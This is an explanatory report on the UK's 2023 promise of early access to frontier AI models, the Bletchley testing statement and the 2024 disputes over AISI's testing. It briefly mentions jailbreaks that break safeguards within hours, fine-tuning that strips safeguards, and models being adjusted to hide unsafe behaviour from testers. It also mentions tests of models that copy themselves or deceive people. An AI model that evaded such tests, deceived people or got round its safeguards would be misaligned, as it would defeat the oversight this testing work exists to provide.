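# The UK's 2023 promise of early access to frontier AI models, and the disputes over whether it was kept

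## The June 2023 pledge and the negotiations over what access meant

In June 2023 three artificial intelligence companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, promised the British government "early or priority access" to their models so that officials could examine them for dangers. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the promise in a speech but did not specify its terms there. No law required the companies to make or keep the promise. Politicians, journalists and the companies have since disagreed about what it covered and whether the companies kept it.

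The promise concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models learn from huge volumes of text, images or sound and can do many kinds of work, from drafting letters to writing software. The companies that train them are called developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and opened its first international office, in London, in 2023. Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by the American company Google, was formed in 2023 when DeepMind merged with Google Brain, according to the AI Now Institute, a US research group. Anthropic, a San Francisco company founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, makes the Claude models. British ministers had little legal power over any of the three, as the journalist Billy Perrigo observed in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), a long reconstruction of the talks between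 the two sides.

### The Taskforce and the case for outside testing

The team that was to use the access, the Foundation Model Taskforce ("foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model), was announced in March 2023, three months before the pledge. Ministers gave it £100 million on 24 April. According to the UK Government's press release that day, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, they planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, to give Britain "sovereign" capabilities. Safety was at first a secondary aim, mostly a way to make businesses and the public trust the technology enough to adopt it. Seven weeks later, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) described the same £100 million as more money for AI safety than any other government had committed.

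On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the Taskforce's chair. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, under the conflict-of-interest terms in the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The team was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. In its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), Hogarth wrote that the department he joined had roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. In November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

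Developers already test their own models and report the results at release in a document called a system card. Hogarth's case for government testing was that without a neutral third party the companies would be "marking their own homework". A developer that finds a serious danger shortly before a launch has to weigh it against the expected revenue and the progress of its rivals. An official has no such stake, though ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain are not perfectly neutral.

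TIME's account slightly overstates the case for a public tester when it says that such testing had until then been possible only inside the companies. Hogarth's report lists ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems before release for the ability to replicate and adapt without human help. But a charity lacked a state's knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, much of it secret, and a state's power to act on bad results. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, told TIME that decisions about such risks needed a body that genuinely represents the public, and that there were few legitimate candidates outside governments.

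Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. If testers find a danger at that stage, the developer can still delay the launch or add safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help). If they find it after release, people are already exposed to it.

### From Downing Street to London Tech Week

Sunak met the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street on 24 May 2023. According to their joint statement that day, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and voluntary steps the companies were considering. The executives agreed to work closely with the Taskforce, but the statement does not mention access to models.

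TIME published a much more detailed account twenty months later. In it, Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunities to risks, and got each of them to agree that British officials could test their companies' latest models before release. The magazine cites two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting for part of this account, but gives no separate source for the agreement on access. Sunak later recalled on the record, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), that the executives had warned him the technology was improving faster and faster and would have large consequences for the state, employment and national security. He said the speed of progress was "surprising even to them".

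There is good evidence that the meeting took place and that it discussed risk at length. It is less certain that the executives agreed at the meeting to testing before release, since the public record from that day doesn't mention it. A verbal agreement in principle that was left out of the communiqué would fit both accounts.

Nineteen days later, Sunak opened London Tech Week, an annual industry conference, and set out a plan for Britain to lead on AI at home, lead abroad and use AI in its public services. As part of leading at home, he said the three companies had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models, "for research and safety purposes". The access, he said, would help build better evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves, and help the government understand the systems' opportunities and risks. These remarks are the entire public text of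 the June 2023 pledge. According to TIME, the government had negotiated the wording with the companies beforehand.

### What the words committed anyone to

The pledge was for "early or priority access", and the two terms can mean different things. Early access would ordinarily mean access before release. Priority access could mean only a place at the front of the queue, or more generous use of a product already on sale. Read literally, the pledge allowed a developer to choose which of the two to give, and a developer that chose priority access would never have to show the government an unreleased model.

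Hardly anyone took the pledge literally. Hersey (2023), in *OpenAI, Google DeepMind to give early access to new AI models*, reported within hours that the companies would share early versions of new models. GovAI, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, took the commitments to mean direct access shortly before release. Even these two readings differ on timing. Officials might receive an early version months before release, while the developer is still deciding how to train and protect the model, but access shortly before release could come only a few days ahead, with the launch date already fixed.

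The meaning of "access" was even less clear. Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* cautioned that it did not necessarily mean complete access to the models or their code. For *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*, Morrison asked all three companies how the arrangement would work. Only Anthropic replied, with one sentence that supported Sunak's work but did not answer the question.

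The phrase "for research and safety purposes" gives a reason for examining the models, but it gives nobody the power to approve or stop a release. Sunak's sentence also did not specify who would receive the access. Morrison took it to be UK researchers, and expected British academic institutions to take on some of the risk analysis. The press release on Hogarth's appointment, six days after the speech, named the Taskforce as the recipient.

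The pledge does not identify the models it covers or commit the companies to showing their best ones. It sets no interval between access and release and no minimum time for the tests. It does not oblige a developer to wait for the results, to fix what the testers find, or to let anyone publish the findings. The government and the companies would have to agree on each of these terms, and the companies controlled the access that the government wanted. Within a week of the speech, *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (The Next Web, 2023) raised the worry that, with no legal framework in place, the companies might come to shape the safety approach to their own technology.

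The loose wording also makes it hard to show that the pledge was broken. A developer that gave officials a brief look at a model already on the market could plausibly claim to have honoured its terms. But this would have disappointed anyone who believed Sunak had secured testing before release, which TIME reports he asked for.

### Hosted access and model weights

TIME reported that after the speech, a small team in Downing Street was still working out what the government had agreed to, because the negotiators had settled the wording but not the technical details. It was unclear whether officials would get the models' weights, whether the models would run on government machines secure enough for questions about nuclear secrets, or whether the companies would just send a link. The type of access would affect how testers could examine the models.

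Suppose the tester wants to know whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers. The tester types in questions or, more usually, writes a program that sends thousands of them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another. The tester scores the answers that come back, rewords the questions and tries again.

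A tester can learn a great deal this way. They can ask questions repeatedly to measure how often the model gives sound advice on a dangerous subject, and compare the results with those of last year's models. They can connect the model to software tools and set it long tasks to see how much it can do without help. They can also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the safeguards.

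But the tester sees only the model's outputs. If the model refuses a question, the tester cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard has blocked it. The developer can help by supplying a version with fewer safeguards, but does not have to. The tester must also trust that the model being tested is the one customers will get. Every question the tester asks goes to a machine that belongs to the company being tested.

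Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a frontier model has many billions of them. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer. A government with a copy could run it on a computer with no outside connection and ask freely about classified subjects. Its researchers could record the activity inside the model as it produces an answer and study how it arrives at that answer, which is called interpretability research. They could also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards, so it gives an idea of what a thief could do with a stolen copy. The developer could not monitor any of this work or stop it by closing an account.

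Some arrangements fall between the two. For instance, a developer can offer fine-tuning as a service on its own machines, which lets the tester alter the model without receiving a copy. Moving a model onto government hardware, however, normally amounts to handing over the weights, since the model cannot run without them.

Sharing weights is risky for the companies because the weights are their product. Copying them costs a tiny fraction of what training does, and a copy cannot be recalled. TIME reported two objections from the companies. If they gave weights to one government, others would ask for the same, democratic or not. They had also spent millions of dollars keeping hostile actors away from their models, and a second copy held elsewhere would need protection too. These objections were self-interested, but the British government would also have been worse off if its safety programme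 had let a foreign intelligence service obtain a frontier model.

### A request made and withdrawn

Officials asked for the models' weights. According to TIME, the companies considered this out of the question, and relations grew strained in the weeks after the speech. The government then concluded that it could run the tests it had in mind through a chat interface and dropped the request, which officials privately admitted had been a mistake. They also concluded that an institute that depended on the companies for access should stay on friendly terms with them.

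Most of this comes from people TIME does not name, but there is firmer evidence that the request was made. In late September 2023 the Financial Times reported on the talks, and several outlets relayed its story. According to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*, the parties had discussed weights, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that sharing them would have "significant security implications". The company preferred to deliver its model through an API and see whether that could work for both sides. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME, "We will ask again, more intensely, if we need that access in the future," which implies an earlier request.

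The other reports add some detail, but they are all based on the same newspaper story and so count as one source. DailyAI reported that officials wanted a deeper understanding than an API allows. People at DeepMind agreed that access for safety research would be useful, while OpenAI did not comment. The summary in Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies' Technology* (2023) includes the key fact that the companies were not required to share any of their technology.

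The two accounts do not fully match. TIME reported that the government "quickly" realised it could manage without weights, but according to the Financial Times, officials were still negotiating to examine the models' internal workings more than fifteen weeks after the speech. An unnamed source close to the government discussions told the newspaper that the companies were not being obstructive and had no simple way to provide access, because these were open research questions. This suggests less strain than TIME described, though someone in the middle of a negotiation has good reason to be polite about the other side.

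Asking for the weights was perhaps a diplomatic mistake. The technical argument that chat access was enough holds for the tests the government wanted to run in 2023, which were mostly meant to find out whether a model could do some dangerous thing. But failing to find a danger with such tests does not show that there is none. Irving told TIME that the science was too weak to rule out all risks, and that with the access AISI then had, some of the experiments that would give more confidence could be run only inside the companies. Still, the weights would have been of limited use to the government at first. It had one frontier AI researcher in June 2023, and according to TIME, AISI still lacked both the infrastructure and the right expertise to search a frontier model's weights for dangers in January 2025.

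### Testing on somebody else's computer

Once the government had settled for hosted access, it had to worry that companies could see its test questions and prepare for them. TIME reported that some researchers feared developers might adjust their models to hide the unsafe behaviour being tested for. Even if no company intended to cheat, the questions could end up in later training data, and a good score would then show only that the model had been trained on them.

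Under the compromise TIME describes, the companies would keep no logs of the tests AISI ran on their servers and would not require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers would not type classified information into the models. TIME does not attribute the terms on logs and names to a specific source or reproduce any document. It is unclear how AISI could confirm from outside that a company was keeping no logs; presumably it had to take the company's word for it.

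The ban on classified material created a difficulty because some of the most alarming subjects are classified. Irving explained on the record that testers work around this by asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. If the model can design advanced experiments or give detailed guidance for the harmless virus, it can do so for the dangerous one.

This inference is reasonable when the danger depends on general skill, since growing a virus in a laboratory takes many of the same techniques whether or not the virus kills people. It works less well when the danger depends on a particular secret, such as a detail of a nuclear weapon's design, because no harmless question will reveal whether the model has that detail. A stand-in also tests the model's ability but not its safeguards, because a filter that blocks questions about smallpox is unlikely to react to one about a harmless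 microbe. Testers have to check the safeguards separately, with questions that look dangerous enough to trigger them.

AISI used tests of this kind on the models it examined before release in 2024. TIME does not date the compromise, so it is hard to tell how much of it was in place during 2023.

### "Deep" access in the government's own reports

The government's public descriptions of the pledge grew more ambitious while its negotiators were settling for less. In the Taskforce's first progress report, on 7 September 2023, Hogarth wrote that the companies had already committed to "deep model access" so that his researchers would not be constrained in their work on evaluations. In the next sentence he described the computing power the team would need for fine-tuning and interpretability research. Weights matter most for those kinds of work, but the researchers could have practised on models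 whose weights anyone could download, so the plan does not prove that Hogarth expected to receive the weights of Claude or GPT-4.

Three weeks later Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, used similar language in Parliament. In a written answer dated 28 September, he stated that the three companies had committed to "deep access", which would give the Taskforce's researchers all the tools they needed (Camrose, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). The next morning, news came out of the Financial Times report that officials were still bargaining over how far they could look inside the models.

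Neither "deep" nor any similar word appears in Sunak's speech or the joint statement of 24 May. The companies may have said more in private than the government published, but judging from the documents, it seems more likely that ministers and officials were describing the access they hoped to get.

The second progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) came out on 30 October, twenty weeks after the speech and three days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park produced a new statement on testing. The research team's combined experience had grown from three years in June to 150, and Hogarth expected a handful of companies to finish training markedly more capable models in the first half of 2024. He now wrote that several large companies, which he did not name, had committed to "early and deeper access", and that the Taskforce had been working with them since June "to secure this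 world first model access". This wording leaves open whether some access had already begun. But Hogarth reported no model that his team had tested before its release, though he had every reason to announce a success.

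## The Bletchley Park statement of November 2023 and what companies promised in writing

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a broad statement about the risks of AI. On the second day, Britain, nine other countries, the European Union and the leading AI companies met to discuss testing. The UK government's record of that session is *Safety Testing* (2023), the Bletchley testing statement.

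The two texts are easy to mix up. The next day, Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) credited 27 governments with an agreement to test models, although only ten countries and the EU took part in the testing session. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told MPs on 8 November that China's absence was deliberate. He said the organisers had always meant the second session for "like-minded" countries, and that Chinese AI companies had no customers in the West anyway (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023).

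### The wording of the testing statement

The document is subtitled "Chair's Statement of Session Outcomes", so it is the host's summary of a discussion, and it carries no signatures. In the first sentence, the participants "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. Further down, they acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment. A company could agree with both points without promising anyone access to its models.

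The statement makes developers responsible for devising and carrying out safety testing, as they already did. It leaves outside testing to governments, which recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring it happens, but only for models "developed within their countries" and under local law. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so on an ordinary reading the American government would see to the testing of the next GPT and Claude models, and Britain would do the same for whatever Google DeepMind built in London.

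The statement left room for Britain to test American models, because it said governments could work together "as appropriate" and kept each one responsible for protecting its own citizens from models in use on its territory. Neither qualification required developers to give Britain access. The United States announced its own safety institute that same week, and a company that gave only that institute access to its models could have claimed to be acting in line with the whole statement.

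The statement does not contain the words "access", "agree" or "commit". It does not identify a model, set a date for handing one over, describe what kind of access testers would have, or require a developer to hold back a release until the testers finish. Its only dated milestone is for AISI, which was to have its evaluation process ready for the models due out in 2024. At the close, the participants expressed a "shared ambition" to put the outcomes into practice together.

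Clifford's evidence helps explain why it mattered that companies had no duty to wait. He told the committee that OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, when no other significant company had a similar chat product. He expected very strong commercial pressure to release its successor early, because a model has no customers while it is being tested.

The statement lists ten developers, while Clifford counted nine. The statement lists Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind separately, so nine is the better count of independent companies. Clifford's nine were the seven companies that had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, plus Mistral, a young French company focused on open-source models, and Elon Musk's xAI. Six of the nine, including Meta and Microsoft, had no part in the June 2023 pledge, so Bletchley is the only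 basis for claiming that they promised Britain anything that year.

### From "recognised" to "landmark agreement"

The UK government started using stronger language on the day the statement came out. Its cover page for the document, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), says the participants "have agreed to collaborate" on testing, and its press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, says they have agreed a plan.

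In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's privileged access to their models, but the testing statement contains no such agreement. The claim is also puzzling because most of the companies in the room had not been part of the June pledge, so as far as the public record shows, they had given Britain no privileged access to deepen.

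A week later, the science and technology department repeated the claim to Parliament in writing. It reported in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that the companies had committed to work with AISI and let it test frontier models before deployment. The same document contains a weaker version, in which the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. An independent evaluator need not be a government body, and the department did not explain how the two versions fitted together.

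Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the Commons that day that testing would be "Government-led", according to the debate as republished on the website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). Under the testing statement, developers run tests and governments ensure that outsiders run some too, so "Government-led" was at least generous. Donelan also assured MPs that the models due out in the next six months would be tested before deployment, which she could guarantee only if the companies co-operated.

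Press accounts varied in the same way. The Inquirer's *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* described an agreement on the principle that models should undergo rigorous assessment, which is close to the text. LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023) instead described an agreement to vet models before release. Axios got the number of governments wrong but identified the main weakness: the agreement was non-binding, and it was unclear which models would be tested or when.

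After the summit, MPs who followed the subject closely believed Britain had secured access. Greg Clark, the Conservative who chaired the science committee, told the Commons it was good to have "access to the frontier models that the summit agreed". In December, Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the companies had signed up voluntarily.

| Document | Author | Exact words | Who is bound |
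|---|---|---|---|
| Testing statement, 2 November | UK government, as chair | "recognised the importance" | No company; AISI sets itself a milestone |
| Press release, 2 November | UK government | "agree a plan for safety testing of frontier AI models" | Governments and companies, without specific duties |
| Closing speech, 2 November | Sunak | "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models" | The companies present, on unspecified terms |
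| Oral evidence, 8 November | Matt Clifford, to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | "will work with Governments, including national security actors, to do pre-deployment testing" | Nine developers, without legal force |
| Written statement, 9 November | Science and technology department, to UK Parliament | "commitments from companies in attendance to work with the Institute" | The companies present |
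| Commons statement, 9 November | Michelle Donelan, in Parallel Parliament | "an agreement on Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models" | Not specified |
| Oral evidence, 13 December | Michelle Donelan, to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | "voluntarily signed up to that landmark agreement" | The leading AI companies, voluntarily |

### Clifford's evidence on access

Clifford gave the fullest account of anyone involved in the summit and was franker than the ministers about the agreement's limits. He told the committee that the companies had entered it in good faith, but that it was not a law and they could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

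When the Labour MP Dawn Butler asked whether the developers had agreed to full access, Clifford referred her to the testing statement, which he said showed that they had agreed to provide access consistent with testing for extreme national security risks. The statement does not mention access. Perhaps Clifford was describing what he understood the companies to have accepted at the meeting or in the talks beforehand, and assumed that the text reflected it.

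He also disclosed that the access agreements with the three companies that had first pledged access in June were still under negotiation, almost five months after Sunak's announcement. He said they were "very complex documents" because of commercial secrets, intellectual property and security.

Some terms may already have been in place. Earlier in the same hearing, Clifford referred to agreements "that we have" under which AISI had "logging-free access", meaning that its test questions would not feed into any future version of a model. His remark, made on the record in 2023, supports part of what TIME later reported about the compromise over logs. It is hard to reconcile with agreements that were still being drafted, unless the two sides had settled that point early and were arguing about the rest.

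Clifford also told the committee that governments should be able to test a model in whatever way the public will be able to use it. If the developer plans to offer a chatbot, testers need only the chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, testers need to be able to do so too, and if the developer plans to release it as open source, they need the full model. For a company such as Mistral, this would mean giving officials the weights before anyone else had them. Clifford said there was agreement on the broad principle, but the participants did not write it into the statement. Including it would have settled one of the main questions that the June pledge left open.

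Ministers used the agreement to explain why they were not legislating. Matt Rodda, speaking for Labour, asked Donelan what would happen if a company stopped co-operating, and how the government would compel a new company to join. She described no mechanism for either case. She answered that a bill would take about a year and the next models were due within six months, whereas the agreement on testing was already in place. She made the same argument to the committee in December. Her argument about timing was reasonable, but it depended on the agreement being as solid as she described.

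### What the companies wrote

On 27 October, six days before the testing session, leading companies published their safety policies, which Donelan had requested the month before, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They wrote the policies themselves, so the policies are a better place to look for a promise than a minister's speech.

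The request, which the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) describes, covered nine areas. Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* is arranged under nine matching headings:

- responsible capability scaling, which means tightening precautions as models grow more capable
- red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and model evaluations
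- model reporting and information sharing
- security controls, including for model weights
- a reporting structure for vulnerabilities
- identifiers of AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI
- preventing and monitoring misuse
- data input controls and audit

None of these nine headings is specifically about government access, though a promise to let British officials test unreleased models would fit under the second or third. Ministers were asking the companies how they managed risk in general. In the written statement to Parliament, the department described the policies as the companies' own positions, published so that the public could scrutinise them.

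Anthropic made a firm promise about delaying releases, which the testing statement does not contain. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company committed to pausing the scaling of its models, or delaying their deployment, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for the level of danger they had reached. It said it had adopted this policy "unilaterally" in September 2023. Because the promise concerned Anthropic's own procedures, the company could keep it without ever showing a model to AISI.

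OpenAI's contribution also seems to have been largely about its own programme. AGORA, a catalogue of AI laws and policies, summarises it in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), an entry that a second editor had not yet checked. According to that summary, OpenAI reported on the voluntary commitments it had made in July 2023 and described its plans for a Preparedness Framework, its internal system for managing dangerous capabilities.

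After the testing session, the companies wrote about it cautiously. The government's press release quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Both welcomed the new institute, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely", but neither mentioned giving it a model. Three days later, Anthropic's *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023) reviewed the week's events. It covered the declaration, the planned scientific report on AI risk and the creation of AISI, but left out the agreement that Sunak had called a landmark. That is surprising, even in a short blog post, if Anthropic believed it had just made an important new commitment.

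The same post contains some of the best evidence of actual access in 2023. Anthropic wrote that AISI's technical staff had already been privately testing frontier models from "labs including Anthropic", but did not specify whether the public could already use those models. Donelan's evidence in December suggests that they were mostly existing models. She said the institute had evaluated "some of the previous models" but not the next generation, because it was not ready. Testing of that kind would satisfy "priority access" in the June pledge, but would not show that anyone had delivered early access.

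In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported progress on the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and at the following summit in Seoul. OpenAI therefore accepted, fifteen months after Bletchley, that commitments had been made there, but it did not say what they were. The update covers security, system cards and the Preparedness Framework as well as testing by the British and American institutes, so OpenAI may have been referring to its October 2023 safety policy as much as to the session on testing.

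### The argument over whether a promise existed

In spring 2024, after press reports that AISI had not received the access it expected, people on social media accused OpenAI and Anthropic of breaking their commitments. In *RobertM's Shortform*, posted on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who work on AI risk, RobertM asked what those commitments were. The only evidence he had seen was an ambiguous statement by Sunak, who had a motive to overstate his success. RobertM later found the government's published plan and added that it did not seem to contain any affirmative commitment by the named companies to submit future models to AISI. He thought critics should hold companies only to promises they had made, because careless accusations weaken the incentive to keep promises. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the companies' safety practices, also suspected that they had never committed to give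 AISI early access.

This reading of the testing statement is correct, but it is weaker as an argument that the companies promised nothing, because RobertM was writing about the government's plan and nobody in the thread examined the October safety policies. TIME also reported that the three companies in the June pledge had negotiated its wording with the government in advance, which makes the pledge hard to dismiss as Sunak's invention.

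Clifford told a parliamentary committee that nine companies had agreed to work with governments on testing before release. He spoke for one side of the deal and misdescribed the text. But he was leaving the job two days later and volunteered that the companies could walk away, which suggests he was not trying to oversell the agreement. One commenter in the thread had heard from many people in AI policy, including some at AISI, that commitments existed. This is anonymous hearsay, but it also suggests that the companies had agreed to something.

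The companies most likely agreed in conversation to the general idea of testing with governments before release, and left the terms to the contracts then being negotiated. If so, they did promise something, but it was too vague for anyone to say with confidence what would break it.

The same commenter argued that, whatever was said in the room, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind must have known that people, some of them in government, believed they had promised to share their models. In the commenter's view, a company that knows this and stays ambiguous so that it can later say it never technically committed deserves some of the disappointment that follows. Another participant objected that nobody has a duty to rebut whatever others make up about them, only a duty not to be ambiguous on purpose. The first commenter conceded that companies need not answer every rumour. Others in the thread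 thought that correcting the prime minister in public would have been awkward, particularly during negotiations over what the commitments should be.

The comparison with rumours seems weak to me as a defence of the companies.

Sunak hosted a session that these companies attended, and the press release announcing the agreement quoted two of their chief executives. The companies also stood to gain from the belief, since Donelan was citing the agreement to Parliament as a reason not to legislate yet. Contradicting Sunak would have been awkward, which is a better excuse, but a company could have published a sentence or two on what it had agreed to without mentioning him.

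The argument therefore holds for the three companies that had been discussing access since June. It is harder to apply to a company like Mistral, which had no part in the earlier pledge. The ministers bear most of the responsibility, because they had the text and described it as firmer than it was. Leaving a mistaken belief uncorrected is also a lesser fault than breaking an explicit promise, as the commenter who made the argument acknowledged.

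## February 2024: the companies' questions about scope, time and consequences

On 7 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley Park summit, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta wanted the British government to explain AISI's safety tests and complete them faster. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), published in China Daily, gives the fullest account of that report. People "familiar with the process" had told the Financial Times that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault. MSPoweruser's shorter account, *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*, adds a question about which tests AISI was running. People close to the companies pointed out that no law obliged them to change a model or delay its release because of the results.

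All the secondhand reports are based on one article, which relied on unnamed sources, and they sometimes disagree about what it said. According to LatestLY (2024), AISI told the companies to test their own models before release, while Gale quotes AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, about governments doing the testing. None of the reports names Anthropic among the companies with questions, though it was one of the three companies in the June 2023 pledge. Still, the complaint is easy to believe, because AISI had not yet published how long its tests took or what procedure would follow a bad result.

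A government spokesperson told the newspaper that testing was already under way. They welcomed "ongoing access" to the most capable models before their release and called this one of the key agreements from the summit. They said AISI would share its findings with developers "as appropriate". If it found risks, they said, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching".

Google DeepMind was the only company whose comment appeared in any of the secondhand reports. According to LatestLY, the company said the government had access to capable models for research and safety, to build expertise over the long term. That is close to the wording of the June 2023 pledge, and it leaves the same doubt about whether officials saw the models before the public did. OpenAI and Meta declined to comment, and none of the secondhand reports mentions a reply from Microsoft.

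Gale presents a LinkedIn post by Hogarth as a rebuttal, but Hogarth was probably publicising his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024). He wrote in the post that companies had agreed governments should test their models before release, and that AISI was "putting that into practice". He had used almost the same sentence in the report, two days before the story came out. The sentence also doesn't answer any of the three questions.

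The progress report announced that AISI had started pre-deployment testing on models from leading companies, but it did not identify them. *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024), a summary by the British technology trade body techUK, names Anthropic and Google DeepMind as examples without giving a source. According to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, the Financial Times reported that AISI was testing both existing and unreleased models, including Google's Gemini Ultra. Digital Watch's account does not make clear whether Gemini Ultra had been released at the time.

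### Which tests

Part of the answer to the companies' first question was in the government's contracts. According to Digital Watch, AISI had allocated £1 million to tests of jailbreaking and spear-phishing (writing fraudulent messages tailored to one victim). It was also involved in "reverse engineering automation", which means using automated processes to reveal how code is structured and what it does. MSPoweruser describes the tools for this as a way to analyse models in depth.

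A developer has practical reasons to want more than that, because different tests need different kinds of access. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, lists what good testing requires, including a "helpful only" version of the model, without the training that makes it decline harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a fine-tuning service, and regular technical discussions with the company's own testers. The company has to prepare and secure each of these, and cannot sensibly start without knowing what AISI plans to test.

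Some companies also seem to have wanted direction from governments in general. Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, interviewed companies and academics for a study of AI testing. He told the Lawfare podcast that companies would love regulators to tell them which evaluations they needed, but that the two sides had hardly discussed it.

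AISI held back mainly because it worried that a developer could prepare for a test it had seen, the same worry that lay behind the agreement on logging. In one early exercise, AISI put 101 microbiology questions to a series of models, and the share they got right rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. A developer that obtained those questions could train its next model to refuse them or answer them badly, which would lower the score even though the model could still answer other microbiology questions. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) adds that companies can game the process by choosing which tests to run.

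The other reason was that AISI was still working out its methods. It had 23 technical researchers in early February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. A detailed list of tests would soon have gone out of date in a field with almost no established standards.

On 9 February, two days after the story, the AI Safety Institute (2024) published a paper on its approach to evaluations. It sets out the same four areas of testing as Hogarth's report:

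- misuse, meaning how far a model helps someone cause serious harm, with a focus on chemistry and biology and on cyberattacks
- societal impacts, including how a model affects the people who use it
- autonomous systems, or what a model can do when it acts online with little supervision, such as copying itself or deceiving people
- safeguards, and how easily an attacker can get round them

This was narrower than AISI's original plan. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), AISI's founding paper, had included large-scale disinformation and persuasion among the possible misuses to examine. By February, the work on misuse concentrated on two kinds of large-scale harm, though the work on autonomous systems still covered persuasion.

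The February paper also describes the types of test. Automated question sets test a model's abilities broadly but shallowly, and experts then probe the subjects where the answers look worrying. In human uplift studies, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as a search engine. In agent evaluations, researchers give the model a goal and some tools and measure how far it gets.

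Some examples gave developers a better idea of the style of AISI's tests, though they were not the set of tests a developer's next model would face. With Trail of Bits, a security company, AISI divided a cyberattack into separate tasks and had experts judge how well language models performed each one. With Faculty AI, a London company, it found that basic prompting broke a model's safeguards immediately and that more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. In another test, a model advising a teenager who liked French and history suggested becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% of the time when they were less so. AISI had prepared much of this material to show the summit's guests what models could do, and cautioned that it was not meant to present robust research.

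AISI said it would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. techUK (2024) told its members that they could still learn which risks AISI prioritised and take these into account when developing their models. AISI likewise said in its *Fourth progress report*, published that May, that the paper had listed the types of test in development and the risks they would measure. That seems a fair compromise, but it did little to help engineers who needed to know what access to set up. Companies would still have to work that out with AISI in private.

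### Which models

Developers first had to know whether AISI would test their models at all. The February paper says that AISI could not evaluate every released model. It would choose models by the estimated risk that they had harmful abilities, based partly on the compute (amount of calculation) used in training and partly on how widely available the models would be. Both models that anyone could download and those kept behind access controls were in scope.

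Compute is a convenient guide because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and a developer knows how much it used before anyone has tested the model. But Early lessons conceded that selecting models this way could miss some that pose risks. It also gave no threshold, so a company could guess that its largest model would interest AISI but could not be certain about a smaller one.

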